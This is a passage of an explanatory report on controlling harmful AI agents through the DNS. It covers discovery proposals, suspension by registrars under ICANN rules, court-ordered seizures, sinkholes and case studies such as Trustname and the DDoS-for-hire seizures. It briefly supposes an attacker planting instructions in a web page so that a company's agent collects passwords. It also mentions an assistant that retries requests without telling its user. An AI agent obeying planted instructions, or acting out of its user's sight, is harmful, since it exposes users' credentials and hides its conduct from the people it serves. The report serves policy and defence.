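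A takeover has a similar effect. The registry can point the delegation to new name servers and replace the fingerprint of the domain's DNSSEC key. The new holder then signs its own records, and clients receive a new address and a new key that pass every check. The old operator still has its private key, but clients that follow the DNS no longer accept it.

In practice this is a smaller change than it seems, because the new holder of a domain can already get an ordinary certificate quickly, and DANE removes that step. The bigger change is that CAs can no longer block an agent by refusing or revoking its certificate if clients accept keys based on DNS records alone. DANE therefore shifts power over an agent from CAs to the registrar and the registry. This would help someone trying to stop a harmful agent if the registry cooperates, but make it harder if only a CA does.

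DAN lets the endpoint be on another domain, such as cloudhost.example, while the record with the key stays under travel.example. Whoever controls travel.example then decides which key clients accept from the machine at cloudhost.example. In DNS-AID, if a hosting firm runs a company's list of agents, the client looks for the TLSA record under the firm's name, so the firm controls the key rather than the company.

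Most of this has yet to be realized. By default, a DNS-AID client falls back to ordinary certificates when there is no TLSA record, so a company can publish both kinds of proof without relying on either alone.

### Standing at the IETF

All four proposals are individual Internet-Drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it. The IETF has not adopted any of the four as a standard.

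| Proposal | Date of draft | Expiry date | Authors' organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS-AID | May 2026 | November 28, 2026 | Infoblox, Deutsche Telekom, Amazon; one author is unaffiliated |
| AID | September 2026 | March 6, 2027 | Open Agent Registry |
| DAN | June 2026 | December 7, 2026 | Verisign |
| ANS v2 | April 2026 | October 15, 2026 | GoDaddy, OWASP, DistributedApps.ai, Cisco |

An expired draft has not necessarily been rejected, and developers can use its design without the IETF's approval. According to Nemethi, AID has been in use since mid-2025 and has software kits in six languages. Its developers maintain their own specification, Agent Community's *Agent Identity & Discovery (AID)* (2026), which reached version 2.1.1 on October 2. ANS has joined the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Riley's *Linux Foundation extends DNS to AI agents with new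 Agent Name Service* (2026) reported the plan in June, and 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service To Bring* (2026) dates the foundation's welcome to November 10.

In October the IETF approved a working group on agent discovery, called DAWN. Its charter, the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), requires the group to consider DNS as a basis for discovery but does not commit it to using DNS. The group will work on discovery within a local network, within an organisation and between parties that already cooperate. The charter excludes searching for agents across the wider internet, managing their identities and judging whether to trust them. Under a timetable the IETF circulated in August, the group would submit a protocol for approval in December 2027.

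If every agent needed its own domain, the companies that sell domain names would sell more of them and could also cut off more agents. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* lists several of these companies as sponsors of rival designs, including Verisign, the registrar GoDaddy and Identity Digital, which reports that it operates more than 34 million domains. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* also raises the concern about commercial motives. The companies' technical arguments may still be right, but their financial interest is a reason to want independent tests.

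### The MCP Registry

The MCP Registry, the MCP project's official catalogue of servers, already uses domain names to decide who may publish, and it needs no new DNS record types. Each entry's name begins with a domain written backwards, so the owner of example.com can publish under `com.example/`, and the travel company can publish a server as `example.travel/fares`.

To prove that it controls the domain, the company publishes a public key in a TXT record or a file on its website. This is much the same as proving control to a CA, which has the company publish a random value instead. The company's publishing tool then signs a login request with the private key. The MCP Registry fetches the public key from the domain, checks the signature and issues a short-lived token for publishing under that name.

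A developer can publish under a name that begins with `io.github` without having a domain. The developer logs in through GitHub and uses their account name. GitHub, rather than a domain registrar, can take away the ability to publish by closing the account.

The MCP Registry makes these checks when somebody logs in to publish. Nothing in the login procedure goes back to entries that are already there, so an entry should survive the later loss of its domain unless the people who run the MCP Registry remove it. What the surviving entry is worth depends on its contents:

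- If it lists a remote server at `https://travel.example/mcp`, clients can still find the entry but cannot reach the server by that address.
- If it points to a program in a public package library, users can still install and run the program, because the package never depended on travel.example.

However, the company can no longer correct the entry, because its next login will fail when the MCP Registry cannot fetch the public key from the suspended domain. An honest company therefore could not post its new address, and a harmful server could stay listed. If somebody else later acquires the domain, they can publish their own key, log in and release a new version under `example.travel/fares`. Users who recognise the old name may not notice that its owner has changed.

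Removing a harmful server from this catalogue therefore requires a decision by the MCP Registry itself. Other catalogues may have copied the entry, and each has to remove its own copy.

### DNS or a separate index

Supporters of DNS discovery argue that nobody has to own the catalogue. Each organisation publishes its own agents under its own name and, as Mozley and colleagues emphasise, clients can connect without going through a third party. A new agent network could also use existing DNS resolvers, which answer in milliseconds, store answers close to users and can check signatures.

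This argument is strongest against an agent registry run by a single company, which could charge for listings or favour its own products. It is weaker as a claim about independence, because the travel company would avoid a new gatekeeper by depending more heavily on its existing domain registrar and registry.

DNS is also poor at search. It can return the record for a name, but it cannot find the cheapest hotel agent in Lisbon. The people who later had to define DAWN were divided over this at a July meeting in Vienna, according to notes that paraphrase the speakers (IETF, 2026). John Zinky thought that a system leading from a name to an agent card might be feasible. Stephen Farrell doubted that DNS could handle a request such as finding an MRI scan. Eric Rescorla considered discovery across the whole internet implausible and called the choice of DNS a "comically premature question". Steven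 Mih objected that many agents have no domain name and that a system built on domains would make them second-class.

Project NANDA, which Ramesh Raskar leads at MIT, starts from a separate index that holds a short signed entry for each agent. Each entry contains an identifier and the address of a longer description, which the operator or a third party can host. The identifier does not have to contain a domain name.

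Unlike A2A, this would let the travel company keep its identity if it lost travel.example. It could change its index entry to point to newtravel.example, and clients that knew the identifier would find the new address. A fraudster whose domain was suspended could do the same. The agent would normally still need a working domain, because its description and endpoint would be at web addresses. Whoever runs the index could cut the agent off for longer, but one refusal would achieve little if several indexes accepted the same agents.

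According to the IETF notes, Raskar argued for a hybrid at the Vienna meeting. Without DNS as the anchor, different parties may maintain an agent's identity, its description and the machine it runs on. Raskar wanted a standard that supports this split, which would let a company use its domain for some of these parts and an index for others. Anyone who wanted to stop the agent would first have to find out which organisation controls each part.

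## Suspension by registrars and registries

Suspension is the most direct measure against an agent's own domain name. The registrar or registry removes the name from the DNS but leaves it registered. To do this, neither needs a court order or access to the machine where the agent runs.

### From a report to a suspended name

Suppose the agent at travel.example starts posing as a bank and asking customers for their passwords. A suspension would usually go as follows.

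1. Someone sends the registrar a report. A registrar under contract to ICANN must publish an email address or web form for this, and it can't make people log in first. ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement*, an advisory for registrars and registries, gives an example of good evidence: the full web address and a screenshot showing whom the page impersonates. For an agent, the equivalent would probably be the endpoint's address and a record of the conversation.
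2. The registrar investigates. It can check things that an outsider can't, such as recent activity on the customer's account. It also has to judge whether the registrant is responsible or whether somebody has broken into an honest company's systems.
3. If the registrar decides to suspend, it sets the code `clientHold` on the domain. It does so through the Extensible Provisioning Protocol (EPP), which registrars use to manage names at a registry. The "client" is the registrar, because, as Afnic explains, the registrar is the registry's customer.
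4. The registry removes the delegation of travel.example from the .example zone. Its servers now reply that the name doesn't exist, and clients lose the agent once their resolvers' stored answers run out. Every name under travel.example fails too, including login.travel.example, and so does the company's email.
5. The registrant asks the registrar to lift the hold. If the registrar agrees, it removes the code, the registry puts the delegation back, and clients can reach the agent at the same name again.

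The registry can also set a different code, `serverHold`, on its own. The registry must then not publish the domain's delegation, according to *Locks*, a guide from Nominet, the .uk registry. The effect on the agent is the same, but a registrar that sides with its customer can't remove the code. ICANN's *EPP Status Codes* explains that a registry's codes take precedence over a registrar's.

Anyone can look up a domain's codes. After a suspension, the public record for travel.example might include these:

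```
Status: clientHold
Status: clientTransferProhibited
```

The second code is a transfer lock. Without it, the company might move the name to a more tolerant registrar and carry on.

ICANN tells registrants to contact their registrar about a hold, even one that the registry imposed. Neither its guide to status codes nor its advisory on abuse provides for an appeal to an independent party. If contacting the registrar fails, the registrant can go to court, but an honest travel company could lose weeks of bookings in the meantime.

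Deleting the name is harsher than suspending it. After a registrar asks for a deletion, the registry keeps the name for 30 days in case the registrar restores it, then releases it about five days later. Anybody can then register travel.example and take over anything that other services still associate with it, such as the client ID that an airline recognises. Nobody else can register a suspended name, at least until its registration expires.

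### What ICANN's contract requires

Each registrar that sells names in generic top-level domains, such as .com and .shop, signs ICANN's Registrar Accreditation Agreement. Since April 5, 2024, section 3.18 of that agreement has required registrars to act against "DNS abuse". (Country domains such as .uk and .fr are outside the agreement and have their own rules.) The definition has five items:

- malware, which is software that runs on a device without the user's consent and disrupts it, gathers sensitive information or gains access to private systems
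- botnets, which are groups of infected computers under an attacker's remote control
- phishing, which means tricking a victim into revealing sensitive information such as passwords or account numbers
- pharming, which means redirecting users to a fraudulent site, typically by tampering with DNS answers
- spam, but only when it delivers one of the other four

Once a registrar has "actionable evidence" that someone is using a domain for any of these kinds of abuse, it must promptly take the steps "reasonably necessary to stop, or otherwise disrupt" the abuse. Evidence is actionable if the registrar can use it, along with other readily available information, to reasonably conclude that the abuse is happening.

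A registrar doesn't always have to suspend a domain used for phishing. ICANN's advisory describes two cases. In one, a five-day-old domain shows only a copy of a bank's login page, and the registrar suspends it within two business days. In the other, the phishing page is on one franchisee's part of a car dealer's domain, which is three years old and also carries the company's email. The registrar leaves the domain up and gives the dealer a deadline to remove the page. ICANN sets no fixed time limit for either response and judges promptness case by case.

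Registries have a lighter duty. A registry that finds abuse must either pass the evidence to the registrar or act itself.

Clause 3.18.1 applies to more than the five listed items. In the version that ICANN (2023) proposed, a registrar must promptly investigate "any reports of abuse" and respond appropriately to each. A registrar therefore can't ignore a complaint just because the conduct isn't on the list, although it has no duty to suspend the domain in that case.

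### Three harmful agents

The agent that asks for bank passwords is the easiest to classify. It is phishing, so the registrar must act once it has the evidence. ICANN's examples involve emails and copycat websites, but its definition depends on tricking a victim into giving up information, and a user whose assistant hands over a password is still a victim. The response might be different if an attacker had manipulated an honest company's agent into collecting the passwords, for instance by planting instructions in a web page it reads. That would resemble the car dealer's case, and the registrar could reasonably warn the company before suspending its domain.

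An agent that breaks into other people's computers is a harder case, because hacking as such isn't one of the five items. The registrar must act if the agent installs malicious software on victims' machines and travel.example delivers that software or controls it afterwards. But an agent running on its operator's own server might log in to a hospital's system with a stolen password and copy the patient records. It would have installed nothing at the hospital, and it might never have used travel.example in the attack. The registrar would then have no clear duty to suspend the domain, and a suspension might not hinder the agent much.

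The registrar may still act under its own terms of service, and registries have such terms too. Identity Digital runs many top-level domains. Its *Anti-Abuse Report Q3 2026* (2026) lists 13 domains reported between July and September in the category of illegal access to computers or networks, two of them on hold.

The third agent gives dangerous advice, such as recommending fatal doses of a medicine, but the registrar has no duty to suspend its domain. Registrars and registries proposed leaving "website content abuses" out of the 2024 changes, and ICANN agreed, according to ICANN's *2024 Global Amendments to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement*. The registrar must still look into a complaint and answer it, and it may suspend the domain if its own terms allow that. Some companies do judge content. Identity Digital lists 340 domains reported for promoting or selling prescription drugs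 without a valid prescription, of which 169 are on hold, and 75 reported for inciting violence or other unlawful acts, of which 10 are on hold.

### The Trustname case

ICANN can end the accreditation of a registrar that fails to act when it clearly must. Registrars need this accreditation to sell names in generic top-level domains. ICANN first ended a registrar's accreditation on grounds of DNS abuse in August 2026, according to NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026).

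Trustname, an Estonian registrar, marketed itself as "bulletproof". Its policy was to give customers the benefit of the doubt and contact them before acting. Even customers who seriously broke its rules could move their domains to another registrar. Murphy (2026), in *"Bulletproof" registrar gets an ICANN bollocking*, describes the company as intensely focused on privacy.

ICANN sent Trustname four formal notices in 78 days. In the first *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026), dated June 10, ICANN found that the company had closed some reports without investigation because the sender used a free email service. In another case, after confirming that a customer had registered a domain solely to spread malware, Trustname told the customer to remove the malicious content, warned that the domain could be suspended within three business days, and advised being "fully ready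 for domain migration". An operator with that much warning can move an agent to a new domain before the old one is suspended.

ICANN's second notice, on June 26, was about domains that impersonated banks and a government tax agency. Trustname suspended them several weeks after the first reports, and only after ICANN asked about them.

In the third case, a suspension failed even after the registrar had agreed to it. By July 2, Trustname had all the information it needed about a domain that was harvesting payment card details. It took nine more days to confirm the abuse, and on July 11 it told ICANN that it had set clientHold. ICANN found the domain still active on July 13. Trustname replied that it had removed clientHold by accident and had restored it, but on July 14 the domain was active again or still active. The hold took effect only after ICANN wrote once more.

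The fourth notice followed on August 26, and ICANN announced the termination the next day. Its grounds were that Trustname had missed a deadline to correct its earlier breaches and had committed at least three serious breaches within 12 months. CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate* reports that ICANN also cited its own measurements, in which the median share of Trustname's domains reported for phishing rose from about 0.7% in January to about 10% in August.

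The termination took effect on September 11, 93 days after the first notice. It stopped Trustname from registering new names in generic top-level domains but did not take existing domains offline. Under ICANN's procedure, another registrar takes over a terminated registrar's names, and customers keep them at no extra cost and with the same expiry dates. ICANN's *Bulk Transfers* lists many earlier transfers after terminations or company sales. A harmful agent on a Trustname domain could therefore have stayed online unless someone suspended that domain separately. The new registrar has the same duties under section 3.18, so people with evidence can report the domain again there.

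### How often and how fast suspension happens

Trustname was an extreme case, but registrars and registries with no such reputation also leave many suspicious domains in place. The consulting firm Interisle (2026) compared new registrations with blocklists, the lists of dangerous domains that browsers, email providers and others use to protect users. Registrants created almost 85 million names in generic top-level domains during 2025, and about 8.5 million of them (10%) had appeared on a blocklist by May 18, 2026.

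Interisle then looked at individual top-level domains to see what had happened to the listed names. It also searched for related names that the blocklists had missed. To count as related, a name had to come from the same registrar within minutes of a listed one, use the same hosting and follow the same naming pattern. The results for three of them were:

| Top-level domain | Names on a blocklist | Of these, removed from the DNS | Related names not on a blocklist | Of these, removed |
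|---|---|---|---|---|
| .loan | 76,892 | 5,541 (7.2%) | 31,774 | 0 |
| .pink | 19,419 | 3,156 (16.3%) | 8,795 | 0 |
| .gift | 528 | 49 (9%) | 332 | 0 |

The counts of removed names run to September 2025, except the 5,541 for .loan, which covers removals before each name's first anniversary. Interisle chose .loan and .pink because they had grown unusually fast, so they are probably worse than average. It picked .gift at random from small top-level domains with no history of abuse, and the removal rate there was still low. Most listed names stayed in the DNS, but these figures don't measure how often registrars reject good evidence, because a name can be on a blocklist without anybody having reported it to the registrar.

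Identity Digital, which runs .pink, says it placed 8,922 domains on hold between July and September 2026. It placed 6,230 of them, or about 70%, on hold within 24 hours of an abuse report and before referring the case to the registrar. The company's breakdown by type of abuse adds up to about 13,000 holds rather than 8,922, so the totals need some caution.

The two sets of figures are compatible because Identity Digital measured how quickly it acted on the domains it decided to suspend, while Interisle measured what share of all listed domains anyone had removed. The figures also cover different years. A well-run registry may act against a phishing agent within a day if it accepts the evidence, but an agent that nobody reports may stay up until its domain registration expires.

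None of the suspensions described by ICANN, NetBeacon, Interisle or Identity Digital was aimed at an AI agent or an MCP endpoint. Some may still have occurred without being labeled that way. Identity Digital sorts its cases by type of harm, so it would count an agent that collected passwords as ordinary phishing. How registrars would treat evidence from a conversation with an agent can only be inferred from the contract.

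### Replacing a suspended domain

A criminal whose domain is suspended can buy another quickly and for very little money. Interisle found names on sale for as little as 49 cents. On November 25, 2025, one registrar created 10,848 .bond names in a little over five hours. All of them were meaningless strings of letters and numbers that later appeared on blocklists. The registrar was selling .bond names for 75 cents around that time, so the whole set would have cost about $8,100.

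Interisle estimates that 88% of the domain names registered in 2025 and blocklisted by the end of April 2026 came from bulk registrations, which it defines as ten or more listed names from one registrar with no more than ten minutes between registrations. Some criminals also leave new names unused for months, because security software rates older domains as more trustworthy. An operator who does this already has a replacement when the first name is suspended.

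On May 29, 2025, the United States sanctioned FUNNULL, a large buyer of domain names that provides internet infrastructure for investment scams, and barred American companies from dealing with it. Even so, most of FUNNULL's .loan names stayed in the DNS, and the company then registered thousands more names, including large sets at American registrars.

A phishing agent also has few of the sign-in arrangements and partnerships that make it hard for an established travel company to change domains. If it finds its victims through text messages, it only has to put the new address in the next message. Suspension still breaks the links in old messages, but the operator can keep buying new domains as long as registrars sell them.

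Suspending names in batches would make it harder for criminals to switch to spare domains. If a registrar finds that travel.example is being used for phishing, it could check which other names the same customer bought that day. Registrars are well placed to do this because they can see customers' payment details and IP addresses, which outside researchers can't. ICANN encourages registrars to monitor their domains, but the duty to act in section 3.18.2 concerns domains already being used for abuse, so it is harder to apply to a spare that the criminal hasn't used yet.

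### Agents on a shared domain

Many developers put a service on a hosting platform instead of giving it its own domain. The platform gives each customer a name under the platform's domain, so the travel agent might be at travel-42.cloudhost.example. The .example registry has an entry for cloudhost.example but none for travel-42, because the platform creates names at that level itself. If the registrar or registry suspends cloudhost.example to stop this agent, it also takes down every other customer on the platform.

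Criminals already use platforms this way for phishing pages. Mohamed Hamed, who heads the security company PhishEye, published an analysis on December 4, 2026, in CircleID's *Phishing Has Moved Below the Registrable Domain, but Abuse Policy Has Not*. Hamed's company counted 29,300 phishing indicators, meaning web addresses, domains and IP addresses that it had first seen between July 15 and October 20. They came from public feeds such as OpenPhish and PhishTank, and from the company's own searches of Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of certificates that CAs have issued. It then sorted the indicators by where the phishing was hosted:

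| Location | Indicators | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A domain of its own | 19,717 | 67.3% |
| A hosting platform's domain | 9,169 | 31.3% |
| An IP address with no domain | 414 | 1.4% |

Google, Cloudflare, Vercel and GitHub accounted for 83% of the phishing on platforms. Google had 3,560 of these phishing indicators, and Cloudflare had 2,354.

Each indicator is one address, so the figures don't measure how many people each page deceived, and the feeds contain only what somebody has detected. The first row combines domains that criminals registered with legitimate sites that they hacked, because the data can't separate the two. Suspension is often the wrong remedy for a hacked site, as in ICANN's example of the car dealer, so the share of phishing that registrars can sensibly stop by suspension is probably below 67%.

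Hamed's example is an invented phishing page under pages.dev, a domain on which Cloudflare hosts its customers' projects. A bank that follows the usual procedure looks up the registrar of pages.dev and reports the page to it. The registrar can't do anything useful, because almost all the other projects on that domain are legitimate and only Cloudflare can remove the single page.

The same would be true of an agent. If the platform's customers share one A2A endpoint and differ only in their `tenant` values, the harmful agent doesn't have its own name in the DNS. The platform can then do more than a registrar, because it can shut down the agent's program without affecting its other customers. However, section 3.18 binds registrars and registries, and a hosting platform doesn't take on that duty by registering a domain. Whether it acts depends on its own rules and the law where it operates.

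### Error, due process and private censorship

Christian Dawson, who heads the i2Coalition, a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, argues in CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn't, About DNS Abuse* against treating Interisle's findings as a reason to suspend every blocklisted domain. Some lists include suspected scams and other entries with no specific type of abuse, so a listing doesn't prove DNS abuse under the contract. Registrars also can't remove a single bad page. On an ICANN mailing list, Karl Auerbach (2026) compared blocklist entries to hearsay and suggested using them only to pick out registrations for a closer look.

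Karen Rose and Greg Aaron of Interisle replied in *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse*, published on CircleID, that security professionals build these lists from observed abuse, and that the lists miss more abusive domains than they wrongly include harmless ones. Interisle's report estimates that criminals registered about 98% of the listed names themselves, and that the rest belonged to people whose sites were later hacked. Even if that is right, the remaining 2% is about 170,000 domains, so a registrar that automatically suspended every listed name would punish many victims of hacking. Using the lists to start an investigation, as Auerbach suggests, avoids most of that harm and is compatible with Interisle's call for registrars to do more.

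Mistakes may be more likely with agents than with websites. A registrar can usually open a phishing page and see what the victim saw. An agent may answer each client differently, and someone could invent a transcript to harm a competitor. The registrar could test the agent, but failing to reproduce the harm wouldn't prove that the report was false.

Suspension also raises a due process objection, because the registrar investigates, decides and hears the complaint afterwards, often without a court or public authority taking part. In the quarter when Identity Digital placed 8,922 domains on hold, it received four law enforcement requests, covering 100 domains in total. A travel company whose agent becomes unreachable after a suspension may have had no chance to explain beforehand.

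The best argument for suspending a name without a court hearing is that speed matters and a suspension is reversible. A hearing before every suspension would give a phishing agent weeks to collect passwords, and a registrar that makes a mistake can restore the name by lifting the hold. ICANN also requires registrars to weigh the damage to innocent users and to keep records of what they did. The argument is weaker for a business that depends on its agent, since restoring the name doesn't bring back the bookings the business lost.

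Better rules for the people who send reports could reduce mistakes. Identity Digital's contracts with a few "trusted notifiers" set standards of evidence and require the notifiers to approach providers closer to the content, such as the host, before the registry. The newer Trusted Notifier Network relies on accountability, rewards and indemnity, according to CircleID's *Where Does the Trusted Notifier Fit?*.

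The last objection is that registrars could become private censors. In the case of the agent that gives dangerous advice, people disagree about which advice is dangerous, and a registrar has no special knowledge of medicine or politics. ICANN's narrow definition is a partial safeguard because it never requires a registrar to judge an agent's opinions. ICANN staff have defended the definition as deliberately limited. Andrew Campling, a consultant, discusses their defence in CircleID's *DNS Abuse and Criminal Infrastructure* and thinks the industry should instead examine whether its own practices and contracts help criminals.

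The definition limits only what ICANN can demand, so registrars and registries can write broader terms. A company can usually transfer its name away from a strict registrar, but the registry's rules still apply after the transfer. If a registry decides that certain advice breaks its rules, the decision applies to every agent with a name under that top-level domain, whichever registrar sold the name.

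## Court-ordered seizure, redirection and blocking of domains

When a registrar suspends travel.example, the name stops working. A court can go further and give control of the name to someone else, such as the police. The name then works again, but it leads to a machine the new holder chose, and the agent's clients may connect to that machine without noticing the change.

### From a court order to new name servers

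Suppose the travel agent steals card numbers and an American company runs the .example registry. A seizure would usually go as follows.

1. Prosecutors give a judge a sworn statement that connects the domain to the crime, and the judge issues a seizure warrant. A private company can get a similar result in a civil lawsuit by asking for a temporary restraining order. In both cases the registrant may find out only afterwards.
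2. The prosecutors serve the order on the registry or the registrar. Piscitello (2012), in *Guidance for Preparing Domain Name Orders, Seizures & Takedowns*, a guide from ICANN's security staff, advises them to list every change they want, with a deadline and an end date.
3. The registry replaces the name servers in the delegation:

```
before   travel.example.   NS   ns1.dnshost.example.
after    travel.example.   NS   ns1.newholder.example.
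```

4. If the domain uses DNSSEC, the registry also removes the fingerprint of the old signing key or replaces it with the new holder's. Otherwise, resolvers that check signatures would reject the new answers.
5. The registry locks the name so that the registrant and registrar can't reverse the change. Clients reach the new servers once their resolvers' stored answers expire.

The new holder can use the name in several ways. Piscitello calls the simplest "seize and take down", in which the name stops resolving, as in a suspension. In "seize and post notice", visitors see a page announcing the seizure. In "seize and operate", the new holder runs a replacement for the old service. If the service controlled a botnet, the replacement can send the infected machines different commands.

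A seizure notice is a web page meant for people. An assistant that requests `/.well-known/agent-card.json` expects JSON, so if it receives the notice instead, it will probably just report an error, and its user may never learn why the travel agent disappeared.

Some orders are hard to carry out. A sealed order forbids the registry from telling the registrar about it, but the registry may need the registrar's help to change the registrant's contact details. Orders also rarely deal with the annual registration fee, which somebody must keep paying while the seizure lasts.

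### What a sinkhole records

A sinkhole is a server that receives the traffic meant for a seized name and records who still connects. What it can reveal about an agent's clients depends on how far each connection gets:

| Stage | What the new holder learns |
|---|---|
| DNS lookup | The name requested, the time and the address of the client's resolver |
| Start of the TLS handshake | The client's IP address and usually the name it wants to reach |
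| After a completed handshake | The whole request, including any API key or access token and the task itself |

In the travel agent's case, the last row could include passengers' names and travel dates. Other agents would also send requests to the sinkhole if the travel agent had given them a webhook under travel.example. An airline's authorization server might download `https://travel.example/client.json`, and that request would show investigators where the agent had been buying tickets.

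The domain's new holder needs its own valid certificate to receive requests from clients that check certificates, because it can't use the agent's old one without the private key. Until it has one, these clients end the connection before sending the request. The delay may be only minutes, because whoever controls the domain can pass a certificate authority's check. Clients that rely on certificates alone will then accept the sinkhole as travel.example.

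Clients that saved the travel company's signing key would still reject a new agent card from the sinkhole. A client that has the old card and uses the endpoint at cloudhost.example might never contact the sinkhole.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) uses an unusually detailed log of requests to seized domains. The domains belonged to DDoS-for-hire services, websites that flood a target with traffic for customers who pay a few dollars a month. Police in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands led an operation against these services, and the seized domains redirected to a page that the researchers hosted. Between December 14, 2022 and July 31, 2023, the page received 20.7 million requests, which the researchers grouped into 2.7 million visits.

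About 31% of the visits came from search engines and other bots. Another 70,500, or 2.65%, came from programs trying to order attacks automatically, which are the nearest equivalent in the study to an AI agent's clients. Visits from these programs fell from around 1,400 a day to fewer than 300 within a week of the first seizures.

Months after the seizure, orders for three-hour attacks on the same few targets were still arriving under a single customer's API key, at one point about 500 times a day. The customer had apparently not noticed that the service was gone. An AI assistant that retries failed bookings without telling its user could also keep sending requests to a seized domain.

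The log contained this customer's key, targets and chosen ports, but not the customer's identity. Vu and colleagues suspected a reseller but couldn't confirm it. Investigators would have similar trouble identifying the customer behind an assistant in a data centre, because its IP address belongs to the hosting company. They would have to ask that company for the customer's name or find it in the request.

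The log ended in early August 2023, when the domain registrations lapsed. If the police also let the registration of travel.example lapse, a stranger could eventually register the name and receive any traffic still sent to it.

### Which courts can reach which names

A court order works only against somebody who has to obey the court. Verisign, which runs the .com registry, has its headquarters in Virginia, so an American court can order it to redirect any .com name, even if the registrant lives in Brazil, the registrar is German and the agent runs in Singapore.

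If the registry is abroad, a court may still have jurisdiction over the registrar. In the first round of seizures that Vu and colleagues studied, 43 of the 49 domains had been registered in the United States, 40 of them through one company, Namecheap. In the second round, 9 of 13 had been. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some operators had begun moving their domains elsewhere. American investigators left one service to local police because its domains and hosting were all outside the United States.

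Country-code domains are subject to the law of their own country or territory. The U.S. Justice Department obtained authority to seize four domains connected with LabHost, a service for making fake websites that operated through Lab-host.ru. An American warrant doesn't bind the registry of .ru, which is in Russia. Even a friendly registry may be slow to act on a foreign order. Piscitello warns that a recipient may delay if it can't verify who issued an order, and that some orders concern conduct that is legal in the country where the site is hosted.

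An AI agent is more likely to use a .ai domain. These domains belong to Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean, so the surest way to seize travel.ai from the registry is an order that Anguilla's courts or government will enforce. But Identity Digital, an American company, has run the registry's technical systems for Anguilla since 2025, and American registrars sell many .ai names. An American court could try ordering either Identity Digital or an American registrar to act. Ordering the registrar is easier, because Identity Digital works for a foreign government that might object.

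The root stands above all of these registries, but it is poorly suited to acting against a single agent. The dispute over .su, the old domain of the Soviet Union, shows how little control it gives. ICANN's policy is to retire a country domain after the country's code leaves an international list, a process that normally takes five years and at most ten. The Soviet code left the list in the early 1990s, but according to CircleID's *Thirty-Five Years Later, Moscow Comes Looking for the Soviet Union’s Domain*, formal notice of a phase-out came only in February 2025, with 2030 as the default date.

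ICANN can remove .su from the root but can't make its Russian operator stop answering queries. Most of the world's resolvers would then report that .su names don't exist, but any resolver configured to query the Russian servers directly could still find them. Removal would also affect every other name under .su, and an analysis on CircleID covered more than 100,000 of these. The Russian state has much finer control. Since September 1, 2026, anyone who wants to register or renew a .su name, or edit its DNS records, must first prove their identity to the state.

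### The seizures of DDoS-for-hire sites

Vu and colleagues also measured whether the seizures reduced the harm. On December 14, 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 services, which removed about half of the services then operating. A second round followed in May 2023.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Domains seized | 49 | 13 |
| Services affected | 48 | 11 |
| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
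| Median time until they returned | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to returning | 8 hours | 2 hours |

Most of the returning services kept their old name and changed only the ending. They announced the new addresses on Telegram, and some gave customers extra days to make up for the interruption.

Many customers didn't move to the new domains from the first round, which attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones had. The second round reduced visits to those domains by a further 70%, but traffic recovered within two weeks. These figures are estimates from the company Similarweb. For the seized domains, its estimates were lower than the counts in the researchers' own log but rose and fell with them fairly closely (a correlation of 0.81).

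The researchers counted attacks by combining four sources: two networks of decoy machines that attackers try to misuse, alerts from customers of the security company NETSCOUT, and the totals that the services advertised on their own websites, collected every Monday. They used a statistical model to account for long-term trends and seasonal changes.

All four sources showed a significant drop after the first round. In the raw weekly counts, the drop ranged from about 18% in the services' own figures to about 50% in one decoy network, and Vu and colleagues put the overall effect at 20–40%. The effect lasted six weeks at most. The second round had no significant effect in any of the four sources.

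Even 20–40% may overstate what the seizures achieved. Attacks often fall around Christmas, and two of the four sources had recorded a significant drop in the same season a year earlier, when there were no seizures. Besides seizing domains, the police arrested seven people at the time of the first round, set up fake attack services to frighten customers, and bought search advertisements warning that such attacks are illegal. Some of the 23 services that never returned may have closed for fear of arrest.

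Two large services that together accounted for more than half of the advertised attacks survived both rounds of seizures, and new services opened. The seizures did lasting damage to individual services but only briefly reduced the number of attacks. If similar agents are easy to find, seizing a harmful agent's domain could likewise deprive it of most of its clients without making that kind of harm much less common.

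Investigators can also follow an operator to its new address. LummaC2 was a service that rented out password-stealing software, and its customers logged in through web pages. The Justice Department seized two of its domains on May 19, 2025. The administrators told customers about three replacements the next day, and the government seized those the day after. It could act this quickly because the administrators had announced the new domains in a channel that investigators could evidently read. Microsoft brought a separate civil action against 2,300 domains connected with the same software.

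LummaC2 also shows how seizing a domain can hinder software that attacks other people's systems. Such software can send its attacks without a domain name, but its customers or operators may need one to control it. In August 2026 the FBI disabled two hacking tools by seizing three domains that prosecutors linked to Chinese government-backed hackers, according to Defense One's *FBI disables China-linked hacking tools used against US agencies* (2026). Seizing travel.example could similarly disrupt an attacking agent that receives its commands through that domain.

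Seizing a domain does not shut down the servers behind it, however. After US authorities seized another seven domains in October, CircleID's *US Seizes Seven Domains Linked to Alleged Chinese Cyber Espionage Operation* noted that the operators might restore their tools under new names. In November, the authorities went further against Gootloader, malware that they blame for ransomware attacks on at least 44 victims in the United States. Phillips (2026), in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks, seizes web domains*, reports that they removed it from more than 100 servers as well as seizing domains.

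### Conficker and names generated in advance

Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, used the date to calculate a new list of domains each day. Every infected machine generated the same list and tried to contact domains on it, so the worm's operators could regain contact with the machines by registering just one of them.

Security researchers took the program apart and found the formula it used to generate domain names, so they too could calculate the names in advance. The first version produced 250 names a day in five top-level domains. A group that included Microsoft, ICANN, registries and security companies registered or blocked the names before the operators could use them. The group pointed many of the names at sinkholes, which let it count infected machines.

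Controlling the right domain did not let it give those machines orders, though, because Conficker checked a digital signature on anything it downloaded, and only the worm's operators had the private key.

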